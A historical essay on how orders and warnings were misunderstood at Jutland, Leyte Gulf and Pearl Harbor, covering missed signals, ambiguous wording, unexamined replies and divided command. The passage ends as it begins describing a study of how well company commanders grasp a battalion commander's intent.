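According to *Decryption and Intelligence*, Jellicoe received the message at 12:48. Less than four hours later, a British cruiser reported Scheer's battle fleet at sea. Blanche's report shows the main fleet making 15 knots at noon and not speeding up until 2:43. At 20 knots from 12:48, Jellicoe would have been nearly ten miles farther on by then and had about half an hour more daylight for the battle. He might not have hurried, though, since he was trying to save his destroyers' fuel. The mistake also shook his confidence in the Admiralty's intelligence. That night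 the Admiralty correctly told him the Germans were going home past Horns Reef, but he did not act on it.

### The turn that the battleships missed

Beatty had stationed Evan-Thomas's battleships five miles from Lion, too far for flag signals. One cruiser relayed signals between Lion and the cruiser screen, but Beatty assigned no ship to do the same for the battleships.

At 2:20 Beatty heard that German ships were in sight to the east-south-east. At 2:32 Lion used flags to signal a turn to the south-south-east, and the other battlecruisers followed. Evan-Thomas's officers could not read the signal. The despatches show that Evan-Thomas had just ordered his own ships to alter course slightly to port, as part of a zigzag, so they were now steering in almost the opposite direction to Beatty's.

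Evan-Thomas's flagship, Barham, turned at 2:38 according to its deck log, or at 2:40 according to most accounts. By then Lion was about ten miles away. Yates thinks Evan-Thomas could have saved only three or four minutes, because nobody in Barham could have seen that the squadron was turning until the second battlecruiser followed Lion. Yates puts the real loss at two and a half to three miles.

Beatty's despatch makes the gap look smaller. He wrote that the battleships had "conformed to our movements" and were 10,000 yards away, about five miles, at 3:30. Yates calculates that they were nearly ten miles from Lion at 3:50, which fits better with Jellicoe's remark that the battlecruisers fought for twenty minutes before the battleships could support them.

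Evan-Thomas later explained that Lion had been sending him changes of course by searchlight. At 2:30 it had repositioned his destroyers the same way. When no searchlight signal came with the turn, he assumed that Beatty wanted him to carry on and would soon give him another course, perhaps to cut off the Germans. This was a reasonable guess about the signalling, but his course was taking him away from the reported enemy.

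In 1927 the government told Parliament that Barham's signal log recorded that the ship received the order to turn by flags at 2:37. Yates believes that somebody altered the log after it left the ship. This is hard to prove, because nobody can now examine the log, and a signalman could have added the entry honestly when writing it up. But Beatty had written privately in 1916 that the battleships had not closed up because "I could not get a signal to them". His note is better evidence than the log because he was admitting a fault in his own command.

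Lion's staff should also have noticed that something was wrong. If Evan-Thomas's officers could not read the flags, they could not have copied them in reply, yet Lion hauled the flags down. Perhaps the staff looked only for answers from the nearest ships.

The missed turn probably did less harm than the later quarrel suggests. The battlecruisers opened fire at 3:48. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1919), the battleships joined in at 4:08, when haze and smoke hid all but two of the German battlecruisers. By then the battlecruiser Indefatigable had blown up. Three miles is about seven minutes' steaming, so a prompt turn might have brought the battleships into action at about the time Indefatigable was lost. Queen Mary blew up at around 4:25, when the battleships were already firing. Beatty could have helped more by ordering the battleships to close up in the twelve minutes before the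 turn. He wrote in his own note that there was "ample opportunity" for this.

### The turn under fire

Shortly before 4:40 Beatty sighted Scheer's battle fleet. He reversed course and ran north to draw it towards Jellicoe. Evan-Thomas was still steaming south, and his ships passed Beatty's at about 4:50.

At 4:48 Lion hoisted an order for the battleships to reverse course in succession. Each ship would turn where the leader had turned, so German gunners could keep aiming at the same spot. Malaya, the last in line, turned early to avoid that spot. If Beatty had ordered the ships to turn together, each would have turned where it was.

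Barham acknowledged the signal, but Lion did not haul it down. *Reports from Fifth Battle Squadron* (Battle of Jutland Crew Lists) gives the time of the turn as 4:53, while Yates thinks the flags were still flying at 4:55. In five minutes the battleships covered about two more miles towards the German fleet.

Yates argues that Evan-Thomas finally turned on his own authority. At 4:55 he hoisted "Observe attentively the Admiral's motions", which told his ships to follow him with or without further signals. Yates thinks he would not have needed this signal if he was obeying Lion. But if the squadron's report is right about the time, he had already begun to turn, and may only have wanted freedom to manoeuvre afterwards. Either way, he had waited several minutes before turning. His four battleships then drew much of the German fire as the battlecruisers pulled ahead, but all four survived.

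### Seymour, Evan-Thomas or the navy's training

Beatty reportedly said after the war that Seymour had lost him three battles. Seymour was his flag lieutenant at Scarborough, Dogger Bank and Jutland, and was not a fully qualified signals specialist, but Beatty kept him on after the first two failures. Wavell Room (2019) blames Beatty, finding that he did not lead the battlecruisers competently at either Dogger Bank or Jutland.

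Yates judges both men less harshly. He points out that nobody knows what went wrong aboard Lion between 2:20 and 2:32, and that Tiger did not repeat the signal to the battleships, as might have been expected. He adds that Beatty did not want a specialist, because he hoped to use few signals and rely on his captains' initiative. This is a weak defence, because sending fewer signals made it more important to get each one right.

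Evan-Thomas's critics say he should simply have followed Lion at 2:32. Barham's captain, Arthur Craig, later said he had suggested doing so. Yates doubts Craig's account because Craig is its only source and had his own reputation to protect.

In *The Rules of the Game*, the historian Andrew Gordon blames the way the Victorian navy had trained its officers. As Yates summarises the argument, Admiral Sir George Tryon had encouraged captains to use their initiative, but after his flagship sank in a collision in 1893, the navy went back to detailed rules and obedience to authority. Arbuthnot's refusal to open fire at Scarborough fits this argument well.

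Beatty's despatch praises two light cruiser squadrons at Jutland that changed direction and spread out to the east "without waiting for orders". Their officers were used to working under Beatty, who expected his ships to follow the flagship's movements whether or not they had seen a signal. Evan-Thomas came from Jellicoe's fleet, where commanders waited for signals, and his squadron had never worked with the battlecruisers. Yates faults Beatty for not explaining his methods to Evan-Thomas. Beatty believed that Evan-Thomas would have done the right thing "instinctively without orders" if they had trained together.

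An unstated assumption therefore explains the first turn better than Gordon's argument does. At 2:32 Evan-Thomas could not know that a signal had not reached him, and Lion's recent use of the searchlight suggested that none was meant for him. Gordon's argument is stronger for the second turn, because at 4:48 Evan-Thomas waited even though he had read the order and could see Beatty's ships going the other way.

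### What the admirals changed

After the Scarborough raid, Beatty noted that a captain might understand a situation better than his admiral. He encouraged his own captains to use their judgment in such cases, but did not make sure that a squadron on loan knew this. Moore left the battlecruisers soon after Dogger Bank, while Seymour stayed.

In his despatch of 18 June 1916, Jellicoe wrote that in future it would not be advisable to station the 5th Battle Squadron far from support. His concern was the unexpected speed of the German battleships, not signals. Beatty succeeded him at the end of the year and issued short battle instructions that gave squadron commanders more room to act on their own. The two fleets never met in battle again, so the instructions were never tested against the German fleet.

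## Sending orders by radio to several commands: Task Force 34 at Leyte Gulf, 1944

By 1944 an American admiral could send orders by radio to ships far beyond the range of Beatty's flags, and officers outside his command sometimes picked up these messages. On 24 October, off the Philippines, Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid learned from one of them of a plan to form a group of battleships called Task Force 34. He came to believe these battleships were guarding a strait to his north. Nobody was guarding it, and the next morning Japan's strongest battleships attacked a group of his smallest carriers.

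American troops had landed on the island of Leyte on 20 October. Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet carried them there and protected them close to shore. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet, with the large aircraft carriers and the fast battleships, covered the landing from farther out.

### Two fleets without a common superior

Kinkaid answered to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the whole operation. Halsey answered to Admiral Nimitz, about 5,000 miles away. MacArthur and Nimitz both answered to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington, a committee in which no member could give orders on behalf of the others. *Halsey at Leyte Gulf* (Coleman, 2006) points out that the first person with authority over both Kinkaid and Halsey was therefore President Roosevelt.

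Nimitz and MacArthur also wanted different things from Halsey. Nimitz had ordered that if Halsey got a chance to destroy the Japanese fleet, doing so would become his main task. On 21 October Halsey complained to MacArthur that covering the transports restricted his operations, and MacArthur replied that this duty was "essential and paramount". Kinkaid's plan assumed that the Third Fleet would intercept any major enemy force coming from the north.

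The Japanese attacked in three main groups. Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita, with five battleships, was to come through San Bernardino Strait, north of the island of Samar, and then turn south to Leyte Gulf. A second group was to enter the gulf from the south, through Surigao Strait. Vice Admiral Jisaburo Ozawa brought four carriers from Japan to lure Halsey away. The carriers had few aircraft, but the Americans had no way of knowing this.

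### The messages about Task Force 34

Halsey's aircraft bombed Kurita's ships for much of 24 October and sank one of the battleships. During the strikes, Halsey prepared for a gun battle in case Kurita kept coming.

| Time | Message | Who received it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October, 3:12 p.m. | Halsey's "Battle Plan": four battleships and their escorts "will be formed as Task Force 34" | The Third Fleet, with copies to Nimitz and Admiral King in Washington. Kinkaid's staff intercepted it. |
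| 5:13 p.m. | Halsey, by voice radio: if the enemy comes out, Task Force 34 will form when he directs | Third Fleet commanders within short range |
| 8:05 p.m. | Halsey is going north "with three groups" to attack the carriers at dawn | Kinkaid, among others |
| 25 October, 2:40 a.m. | Halsey orders Task Force 34 to form, ten miles ahead of his carriers | The Third Fleet |
| 4:12 a.m. | Kinkaid asks whether Task Force 34 is guarding San Bernardino Strait | Halsey, at 6:48 |
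| 7:05 a.m. | Halsey answers no | Kinkaid, after the Japanese had attacked |

In military writing, "will" is often a command. A brigade that "will advance at dawn" has been told to advance. Kinkaid could therefore read "will be formed" as an order that Halsey's ships were already carrying out, although Halsey meant it as a contingency plan. According to Weapons and Warfare, Nimitz, King and Halsey's own carrier commander, Marc Mitscher, also assumed that Halsey would carry out the plan. Nimitz and his staff thought it was the right tactic. These men knew Halsey's fleet better than Kinkaid did, so Kinkaid was not being especially careless.

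Halsey clarified the wording two hours later, so he seems to have noticed that it was loose. Coleman places the clarification after the news that Kurita had turned east again. But Vice Admiral Willis Lee, who was to command the new force, timed it at 5:13, nearly three hours before that news reached him (Lee (1944), in *Report of Operations of Task Force Thirty-Four*). Kurita still appeared to be retreating when Halsey gave the clarification, so the difference between planning the force and forming it may not have seemed urgent.

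Halsey had not sent Kinkaid the original plan, so he had no reason to think that Kinkaid needed the correction. He had less excuse for not correcting Nimitz and King, because he had sent them the plan and they could not hear the short-range voice radio that carried the correction. An officer who intercepts a message cannot be sure of receiving later messages that change it. Kinkaid's staff had one message in a series and treated it as complete.

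The message about "three groups" then seemed to confirm the mistake. Halsey normally had four carrier groups, but he had sent one away to refuel and rearm, so only three were with him. The battleships were still sailing among the carriers and would go north with them. Kinkaid believed the battleships had already separated from the carriers as Task Force 34, so he took "three groups" to mean the three carrier groups and concluded that Task Force 34 was staying behind.

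Both men used the phrase correctly. Halsey could have removed the doubt by writing "with all my forces", but he did not know that anyone thought he had a fourth group nearby. He used "three groups" again the next morning in a report to King, Nimitz, MacArthur and Kinkaid. By then Task Force 34 did exist, with six battleships instead of four, and was steaming away from the strait.

### What each admiral left to the other

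At 7:50 p.m., Halsey decided to go north. Fifteen minutes later, by Lee's account, a night search plane reported Kurita heading east again. Halsey did not change his mind. His pilots had exaggerated the damage they had done, and he thought Kurita was too weak to be a serious danger. He also assumed that Kinkaid's scouts were following Kurita and that the Seventh Fleet would have time to stop him.

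Kinkaid had the same news. In the U.S. Navy's *Preliminary Action Report of Engagements in Leyte Gulf and off Samar Island* (1944), he wrote that Kurita's ships had been "evidently bound for San Bernardino Strait" at half past eight. He sent all six of his old battleships to Surigao Strait, where they destroyed most of the leading Japanese force before dawn. He ordered flying boats to search north of the gulf that night and his escort carriers to search again at daybreak, but he treated neither search as urgent. The flying boats missed Kurita, who came through San Bernardino Strait soon after midnight.

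Some officers in the Third Fleet knew the strait was open and worried about it. Lee and Rear Admiral Gerald Bogan tried to warn Halsey, but his staff did not pass their concerns on properly. Two of Mitscher's officers urged him to speak up to Halsey, and he answered, "If he wants my advice he'll ask for it." These officers had understood Halsey's messages correctly, but their objections never reached him.

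### Kinkaid's question

Around four in the morning, with the battle in Surigao Strait going well, Kinkaid asked his staff whether they had overlooked anything. His operations officer, Captain Richard Cruzen, realised that nobody had confirmed where Task Force 34 was, and suggested asking Halsey.

Kinkaid's question took two hours and 36 minutes to reach Halsey. Kinkaid's flagship had a transmitter powerful enough to reach Halsey's directly, but the communications plan gave the two fleets no common frequency. A naval station on Manus Island, more than 1,500 miles away, had to copy the message and resend it on the Third Fleet's frequency. Halsey replied that Task Force 34 was with his carriers. According to Naval Gazing's *The World Wonders*, the Japanese had opened fire six minutes before he replied.

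By 4:12 it was too late to stop Kurita in the strait, but a prompt answer could still have given the escort carriers more than two hours to move away and arm their aircraft against ships. If Kinkaid had asked at half past eight the evening before, Halsey would have received the question shortly after eleven, even with the same delay, before Kurita had come through the strait. Kinkaid acknowledged in his report that "it was assumed" the Third Fleet was guarding the strait, and that he sent the message to confirm this. He could have asked this short question at any time the previous evening.

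### The battle off Samar

The northernmost group of escort carriers, radio name Taffy 3, had six carriers and seven small escorts. Its main job was to support the troops ashore. At 6:47 one of its pilots reported four Japanese battleships, eight cruisers and several destroyers. The group's commander, Rear Admiral Clifton Sprague, also believed that Task Force 34 was to the north, so he thought the pilot might have mistaken Halsey's ships for the enemy and asked him to check. Minutes later lookouts saw Japanese masts on the horizon.

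Sprague ran for a rain squall while his destroyers attacked the Japanese battleships with torpedoes. Aircraft from all three carrier groups joined the attack, and some pilots who had no torpedoes left made dummy runs to force the ships to turn. Kinkaid's battleships were deep in Surigao Strait, low on fuel and ammunition.

Japanese gunfire sank the carrier Gambier Bay, the destroyers Hoel and Johnston, and the destroyer escort Samuel B. Roberts. A suicide plane sank another carrier, St. Lo, later that morning. Kurita lost three heavy cruisers. The escort carriers held him up for about two and a half hours, according to the British Naval Staff's *Battle Summary No. 40* (1947). Soon after nine he broke off to regroup, and at 12:36 he turned north for good. He never fully explained why. Historians have suggested exhaustion, confusion, shortage of fuel and fear of air attack.

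### "The world wonders"

Halsey began receiving calls for help while his aircraft were attacking Ozawa. The first came from Sprague, and Kinkaid sent four more, asking for battleships and then for carriers as well. Halsey sent his fourth carrier group, which was not with him, to attack Kurita, but kept Task Force 34 heading north.

Nimitz had been following these messages, and at about ten o'clock he sent one himself. He wanted to confirm that Task Force 34 was not at the strait, and to tell Halsey he thought it ought to be farther south. Before transmission, somebody added padding, meaningless words at each end of the message. Codebreakers often start by guessing how a message opens or closes, and padding makes this harder. Futility Closet's *Stormy Seas* (2011) gives the full text. It opened with "Turkey trots to water", followed by the letters GG, which marked the start of the real message.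 There Nimitz asked where Task Force 34 was, and the words "where is" appeared twice. The letters RR marked the end of the real message, and the padding after them was "the world wonders".

The radio staff in Halsey's flagship removed the opening words, which were obvious nonsense. They left the closing words in because these could be read as part of the question, even though the RR in front of them marked them as padding, which a rule told the staff to cut. Padding was supposed to be unrelated to the message, but this phrase happened to fit it very well.

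Halsey rarely saw padding, so he took the words as sarcasm from his commander. He later wrote that he felt as if someone had struck him in the face, and that he threw his cap on the deck. Nimitz had also addressed copies to King, the head of the navy, and to Kinkaid, whose requests Halsey had been refusing, so Halsey could well have thought he was being rebuked in front of both men.

Halsey misread the message as sarcastic, but he was close to right about what Nimitz wanted. He treated the question as an order. Nearly an hour later he ordered the battleships to turn back, and at 11:15 they reversed course with one of the carrier groups. It is hard to say how much the last three words contributed. A question from Nimitz, who, unlike Kinkaid, was Halsey's superior, might have been enough to turn him, and he might have turned sooner without the apparent insult.

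### What the turn achieved

Halsey's turn came too late to help Taffy 3, because Kurita had broken off the attack two hours earlier. Halsey still hoped to catch him on his way back through the strait, but the destroyers needed fuel, and the fleet refuelled them from 1:45 to 4:21 in the afternoon. At 5:01 Halsey went ahead with the battleships Iowa and New Jersey, three light cruisers and eight destroyers. Kurita was last reported entering the strait at ten that night, and Halsey's ships caught only one straggler there.

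*Where is Task Force 34?* (Padre Steve, 2018) quotes the historian Samuel Eliot Morison's view that the battleships would have met Kurita at the strait if they had been detached earlier, without the delay for fuel. Lee's record of courses and speeds supports this. If the battleships had turned at eight, when Kinkaid first asked for them, they would have saved more than three hours and about 75 miles of steaming in each direction. But meeting Kurita might not have gone well, because he still had four battleships and Halsey had taken only two of his six.

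Mitscher's aircraft sank three of Ozawa's carriers and crippled the fourth, which American cruisers and destroyers sank that afternoon. The battleships played no part in these sinkings, and Lee reported that his ships had done no damage to the enemy while they operated as Task Force 34. Some of Ozawa's ships escaped, including two battleships with flight decks, and Halsey believed that Task Force 34 had been within 45 miles of them when he turned south. According to Weapons and Warfare, he always considered that turn his only mistake.

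### Whether the misreading mattered

Halsey left the strait unguarded because he wanted to keep his fleet together against Ozawa's carriers, not because of anything Kinkaid believed. He wrote that he had considered leaving Task Force 34 behind, but feared that carrier and land-based Japanese aircraft would do more harm to a divided fleet. Coleman notes that Halsey could also have gone only part of the way north, staying close enough to strike Kurita. If Halsey had left the battleships at the strait, Kinkaid's mistake would have done no harm. Weapons and Warfare calls Kinkaid's assumption sensible but unverified, and considers Halsey's error "the more egregious", which seems fair.

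The misreading still mattered, because it kept people from challenging Halsey's decision. Had Kinkaid known on the evening of 24 October that the strait was open, he could have searched harder, moved the escort carriers and held back some of his six battleships, since he faced only two in Surigao Strait. He could also have protested to MacArthur or Nimitz. Nimitz got Halsey to turn round the next morning by asking a single question. That might have worked fourteen hours earlier, but Nimitz had little reason to ask until Kinkaid began calling for help.

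Coleman puts most of the blame on the divided command, as does Drew in *Tarnished Victory*. MacArthur blamed Washington for it, and Halsey agreed that the lack of a single authority had nearly caused a disaster. Kinkaid disagreed and called the mistakes "errors of judgment, not errors of organization". Each explanation suited the man who gave it, since Halsey's moved the blame from his own decision to the chain of command and Kinkaid's moved it to Halsey.

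The case for a single commander is fairly strong. In June 1944 Admiral Raymond Spruance commanded both the landing force and the carriers in the invasion of the Marianas. When the Japanese fleet approached, he stayed near the troops, and many of the enemy's carriers escaped as a result. At Leyte neither admiral was responsible for both the landing force and the carriers. A single commander would also have needed a common radio frequency for his two fleets. But he might have made the same choice as Halsey, and even within Halsey's single command, subordinates failed to get their doubts to him.

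Both admirals had an easier remedy that evening. Halsey could have told Kinkaid that he was taking every ship north and that nobody was watching the strait, or Kinkaid could have told Halsey that he was relying on Task Force 34 to guard it. Neither did, just as nobody in Washington had questioned the army's reply from Hawaii before Pearl Harbor.

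## Issuing a warning and reading the reply: Pearl Harbor, 1941

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington warned the Army's commander in Hawaii to be ready for war, but he prepared for sabotage instead. They had a written report showing how he had understood the warning, and they filed it without correcting him. Ten days later, on 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft killed more than 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged 21 ships, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*.

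The Pacific Fleet, under Admiral Husband Kimmel, was based at Pearl Harbor on Oahu. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces that defended the base. Neither man could give the other orders, so their joint plan relied on cooperation. Once the plan took effect, Army aircraft would patrol to about 20 miles from the coast and the Navy would search 700 to 800 miles out. The planners had considered an air raid and thought it most likely at dawn. According to the Roberts Commission's report (U.S. Senate, 1942), the Secretary of the Navy had ranked air attack above sabotage in January 1941.

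### Two warnings on one day

On 27 November, as talks between the United States and Japan were breaking down, the Army and the Navy each sent a warning to their own commander. The Navy's warning is an exhibit in its later Hart Inquiry, and the Army's is in *Critical Period*, part of the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 report.

| Point | Navy to Kimmel | Army to Short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | "This despatch is to be considered a war warning" | "hostile action possible at any moment" |
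| Talks with Japan | "have ceased" | Over "to all practical purposes", with a bare chance of resuming |
| Likely target | The Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo | None; Japanese action is "unpredictable" |
| Task | "Execute an appropriate defensive deployment" to prepare for the tasks in the war plan | "such reconnaissance and other measures as you deem necessary" |
| Limits | None beyond the word "defensive" | Let Japan commit "the first overt act", but without jeopardising the defence; do not alarm civilians or disclose intent |
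| Reply | None requested | "Report measures taken" |

According to testimony in the Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th*, an officer brought Kimmel the Army's message, and the two men remarked that it was essentially the same as the one they had just received. The two messages gave much the same warning, and neither mentioned Hawaii or an air raid.

The Navy's opening sentence is hard to misunderstand, but the places listed in the message were all thousands of miles from Hawaii. The message also went to the commander of the Asiatic Fleet, and the list was more relevant to him. Kimmel responded by strengthening his outposts to the south and west. He also exceeded his authority by ordering his ships to attack any Japanese submarine found near Oahu. But he did not order a long-range air search around the island.

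Nearly every instruction in the Army's message came with a restriction. The order to reconnoitre still stood despite the restrictions, and General Leonard Gerow, the head of the War Plans Division, said the sentence about not jeopardising the defence was meant to protect Short's freedom of action. But he said nobody had discussed whether the message as a whole might read as a "Do-or-Don't" message.

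Several people wrote the warning. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, recorded in his diary that "the main question" that day was what to send General MacArthur in the Philippines. Similar messages then went to Hawaii, Panama and the West Coast. Stimson telephoned the Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, and then softened a flat statement in an early draft that the talks had ended. Gerow and a colonel added other sentences. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, was away at manoeuvres and saw the text the next day. Stimson wanted to send what he called a "final alert", but the message doesn't contain the word "alert".

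Washington had sent Short's predecessor a plainer order in June 1940, which named both the danger and the action to take. He was to alert his whole defence against a possible raid from across the Pacific, and Washington suggested that he call the alert a manoeuvre to avoid alarming the public.

### Short's choice of alert

Short had three levels of alert. No. 1 was a defence against sabotage and uprisings, "with no threat from without". No. 2 added defence against submarines, ships and aircraft. No. 3 sent every unit to its field position for the maximum defence of Oahu. The Navy numbered its conditions of readiness in the opposite order, with Condition I the highest, so a sailor who heard only that the Army was at No. 1 might have thought it was fully prepared.

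Within an hour of receiving the message, Short ordered Alert No. 1. That alert was defined by the absence of an outside threat, which is hard to reconcile with a warning of hostile action at any moment. Short told the Army Board that a higher alert would have interrupted the training of his airmen and the ferrying of aircraft to the Philippines. He also thought Washington was anxious to avoid an incident with Hawaii's Japanese population. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, people of Japanese origin made up 37 percent of the islands' inhabitants, and Short hoped to keep them calm by showing no anxiety himself. But Honolulu newspapers were already printing headlines about a possible Japanese attack over the weekend, so visible precautions would hardly have been the first cause for alarm.

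The order to reconnoitre puzzled him because the joint plan made long-range searches the Navy's job. He concluded that whoever wrote the message had forgotten this, and he did not point it out. But the plan was not yet in force, and he had his own reconnaissance aircraft. Questioned by a member of the Board, he said that the emergency that would have brought the plan into force began at 7:55 on the morning of the attack.

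Short wrongly assumed that the Navy was searching far out to sea, and Kimmel wrongly assumed that the Army was running its radar all day. They met on 27 November and on the first three days of December to discuss the garrisons of Wake and Midway, but neither asked the other about Oahu's defences. At one of these meetings Kimmel asked his war plans officer about the chance of a surprise air attack, and the officer dismissed it.

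Under Alert No. 1, the Army parked its aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. Most needed four hours' notice to fly. The anti-aircraft batteries were not manned and supplied with ammunition, and during the attack soldiers had to fetch automatic weapons from storage. Short had not entirely ruled out an air attack, since he ordered the radar stations to operate from four to seven each morning, which covered the likeliest hours for a raid. He did not mention the radar in his report to Washington.

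The best evidence against Short is that the other commanders who received the warning, in the Philippines, in Panama and on the West Coast, all reported stronger measures than his. MacArthur, in the Philippines, was much closer to Japan than Short was, but the commanders in Panama and California were farther away.

### The messages about sabotage

Later on 27 November, Army intelligence in Washington told Short's intelligence officer that sabotage was probable and that hostilities might also begin. The next day the Army's Adjutant General sent order No. 482, which called for every precaution against subversive activities while avoiding illegal measures, publicity and alarm.

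Short took this order for an answer to his report, though it didn't mention the report. It said that identical telegrams were going to all air stations and that his existing instructions still applied. He replied at length, describing the guards on power plants, telephone exchanges and bridges, and again received no answer.

The Army Board maintained that these exchanges could not excuse Short, since he had chosen his alert before any message about sabotage arrived. The exchanges therefore did not cause his choice. But he kept the same alert for ten days, and during that time Washington sent him an order devoted to sabotage, the one danger he was already guarding against, so he understandably felt no need to reconsider.

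### The reply nobody compared with the order

Short replied to the warning: "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy." He ended with the number of the message he was answering, 472, and did not mention reconnaissance.

Stimson wrote "Noted" and his initials on Short's reply, and Gerow initialled it for the War Plans Division. It bears Marshall's rubber stamp but not his initials. Marshall's office had filed it behind MacArthur's reply, which Marshall did initial and pass to Stimson. Marshall told the Board that he did not remember Short's reply, but that "the presumption would be that I had seen it."

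According to the Board, the War Department assumed that Short was guarding against sabotage as well as carrying out the rest of his orders. Its officials took it that he was doing what they had told him to do, even where his reply did not mention it. The phrase "Liaison with Navy" probably encouraged this assumption, because it could suggest that he had arranged the reconnaissance with Kimmel. *The Question of Sabotage* includes a simpler explanation from the codebreaker William Friedman. He recalled that everyone in America was talking about sabotage, and that Gerow probably thought Short was on the job.

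Friedman's guess fits Marshall's testimony. Soon after the attack, Marshall said he had fully expected a great effort at sabotage in Hawaii and that the carrier raid had surprised him. In February he had written to Short that the real perils were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine, but by November both men were thinking mainly of sabotage. When a writer and reader overlook the same danger, the reader is unlikely to notice that the message omits it.

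Marshall explained that the routine was to send one copy of a message to the responsible division and another to him. Each reader could suppose that somebody else was checking whether Short had done as he was told. Anyone who compared Short's reply with message 472, or even with MacArthur's reply, which lay on top of it, could have discovered the problem in a minute.

Short took the War Department's silence about his report as approval. He testified that he was "a hundred percent convinced that they agreed with it", because they had much more information than he did. Lucan had reasoned the same way about Raglan, who could see more from his ridge. Asking for a report and then not examining it did more harm than not asking, since Short said he would have seen the situation quite differently without the request. Formal confirmation procedures require someone to compare the reply with the original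 message, but here a single question about reconnaissance would have been enough.

### What Hawaii was not told

Short was right that Washington knew more. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in an operation code-named Magic. A study in the CIA's files (1946) calls these messages the greatest source of intelligence on Japanese plans. Very little of this intelligence reached Hawaii. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) notes that nobody told the two commanders that Japanese agents had instructions to report the exact location of ships in Pearl Harbor. Knowing this might have led them to suspect that Hawaii was a target, which neither warning had done.

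Short also didn't know that on 26 November Hull had handed the Japanese proposals, which the American ambassador believed they took as an ultimatum. Short testified that if he had known war was imminent, he would have gone to Alert No. 3. He may well have believed this, but his reputation was at stake when he said it. His command also had some local evidence that war was near. His intelligence officers learned that the Japanese consul in Honolulu was burning papers, and his staff discussed it on 6 December but did nothing. Short denied that anyone had told him.

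Marshall sent Short a last warning on the morning of the attack. He knew from intercepted instructions that Japan would deliver what amounted to an ultimatum at one o'clock Washington time, which was 7:30 in Honolulu. He told Short to be on the alert, but admitted he did not know what the hour meant. The Army's radio could not get through, so its message centre used a commercial telegraph company, without trying the more powerful Navy radio or the FBI's. Marshall did not telephone, partly because he feared a leak. The message reached Honolulu at 7:33, but Short's headquarters did not get the decoded text until 2:58 that afternoon, seven hours after the bombing began.

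Short claimed that a telephone call would have given him time to warm up his planes and meet the attack. This is doubtful because his own alert had left most of them on four hours' notice. The Roberts Commission thought the message would have been too late to be of much use even if it had arrived at seven, as Washington intended.

### How the inquiries divided the blame

The government examined the attack at least ten times, by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's count. The Roberts Commission reported first, in January 1942, and found both commanders guilty of dereliction of duty for failing to confer about the warnings. It cleared Marshall because he had given Short a direct order to reconnoitre. But it also found that Washington's failure to notice the gap in Short's reply, together with the sabotage messages, had tended to make Short think he had done what was required. These findings are hard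 to reconcile, because if Marshall's duty included giving the order and requesting a report, it also included reading the report.

The Army Board, which had more access to Washington's side of the story, still held that Short was responsible for preparing for the worst. According to Time, it also named Marshall, Gerow and Hull as negligent, Marshall because he had plenty of information while Short had little. Stimson rejected the criticism of Marshall, but he was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write the warning and had noted the reply himself. A separate Navy court found that Admiral Harold Stark, Kimmel's superior, had not given Kimmel all the available information about Japan's intentions.

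In 1946 the Joint Committee of Congress found "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty" in Hawaii and in the war plans and intelligence divisions in Washington. Two Republican senators, Owen Brewster and Homer Ferguson, called the majority's conclusions illogical and put more of the blame on President Roosevelt, Marshall and Stark. The committee had argued along party lines for months, but two other Republicans signed the majority report.

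The Department of Defense's 1995 report also spread the responsibility widely. It found that Kimmel and Short had counted on Washington to tell them if Hawaii became a target, while Washington had counted on its warning to make them vigilant and had not looked closely at what they were doing. Fred Borch, who wrote much of the report, later disagreed with part of it. According to HistoryNet's *Kimmel, Short, and Pearl Harbor*, he and Daniel Martinez argue that the commanders did have a tactical warning, because the destroyer Ward sank a midget submarine outside the harbour more than an hour before the bombing. This is a stronger criticism of the Navy than of Short, since naval officers had the news by 7:12 and did not pass it to him.

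The 1946 majority seems to have divided the blame within the Army about right. Short made the first mistake, though he had enough information to avoid it. Gerow's division had the evidence on file and ten days to correct the mistake.

### What a correct reading would have saved

The Roberts Commission believed that the forces on Oahu, properly prepared, could have frustrated the attack or greatly reduced its effect. The claim that they could have reduced its effect is much easier to believe. If Short had ordered Alert No. 2 or 3, the aircraft would have been dispersed and the guns loaded when the Japanese arrived. Even without that preparation, a few fighters and the anti-aircraft crews destroyed about 30 planes.

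Radar could have given some warning. The stations closed at seven, but a trainee who had stayed on to practise saw a large flight about 130 miles away at 7:02. He reported it at 7:20 to an inexperienced lieutenant, who knew that American planes might be arriving and took no action. Short had orders to limit the warning to the "minimum essential officers", and the Army Board thought that the radar staff would have interpreted the contact very differently if they had known how close war was. But 35 minutes' warning would have helped only pilots who were already standing by.

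The ships would have been harder to save. Torpedo planes did most of the damage, and the U.S. Navy describes the Army's air defence of the harbour as a known weakness. Kimmel could have taken the battleships to sea, but his carriers were away, so the battleships would have had no carrier fighters to protect them. The Japanese might have sunk them in deep water with most of their crews. A long-range search to the north might have found the Japanese carriers, though the Navy could not have searched in every direction for long.

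The garrison also could not have stayed on a full war footing indefinitely, and by 7 December it would have been on one for ten days. Scattering the aircraft and keeping ammunition beside the guns would have been much less tiring than manning every position.

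## Measuring whether subordinates understand a commander's intent

Historians have to infer what a commander meant in a battle from orders, letters and later testimony, but in an exercise researchers can ask him before he knows what his subordinates will do. The U.S. Army officer Lawrence Shattuck did this with four of the army's battalions in the 1990s and described the results in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*.

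### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises each

Two of the battalions were armor, one was mechanized infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs, which they briefed back to him. The company commanders had far more time and contact with the sender than Lucan or Franklin had. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders, but the battalion commanders knew it was about intent and may have taken more care than usual.

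An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the companies from carrying out their task, though they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the second, the companies had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to guide a decision in both situations.

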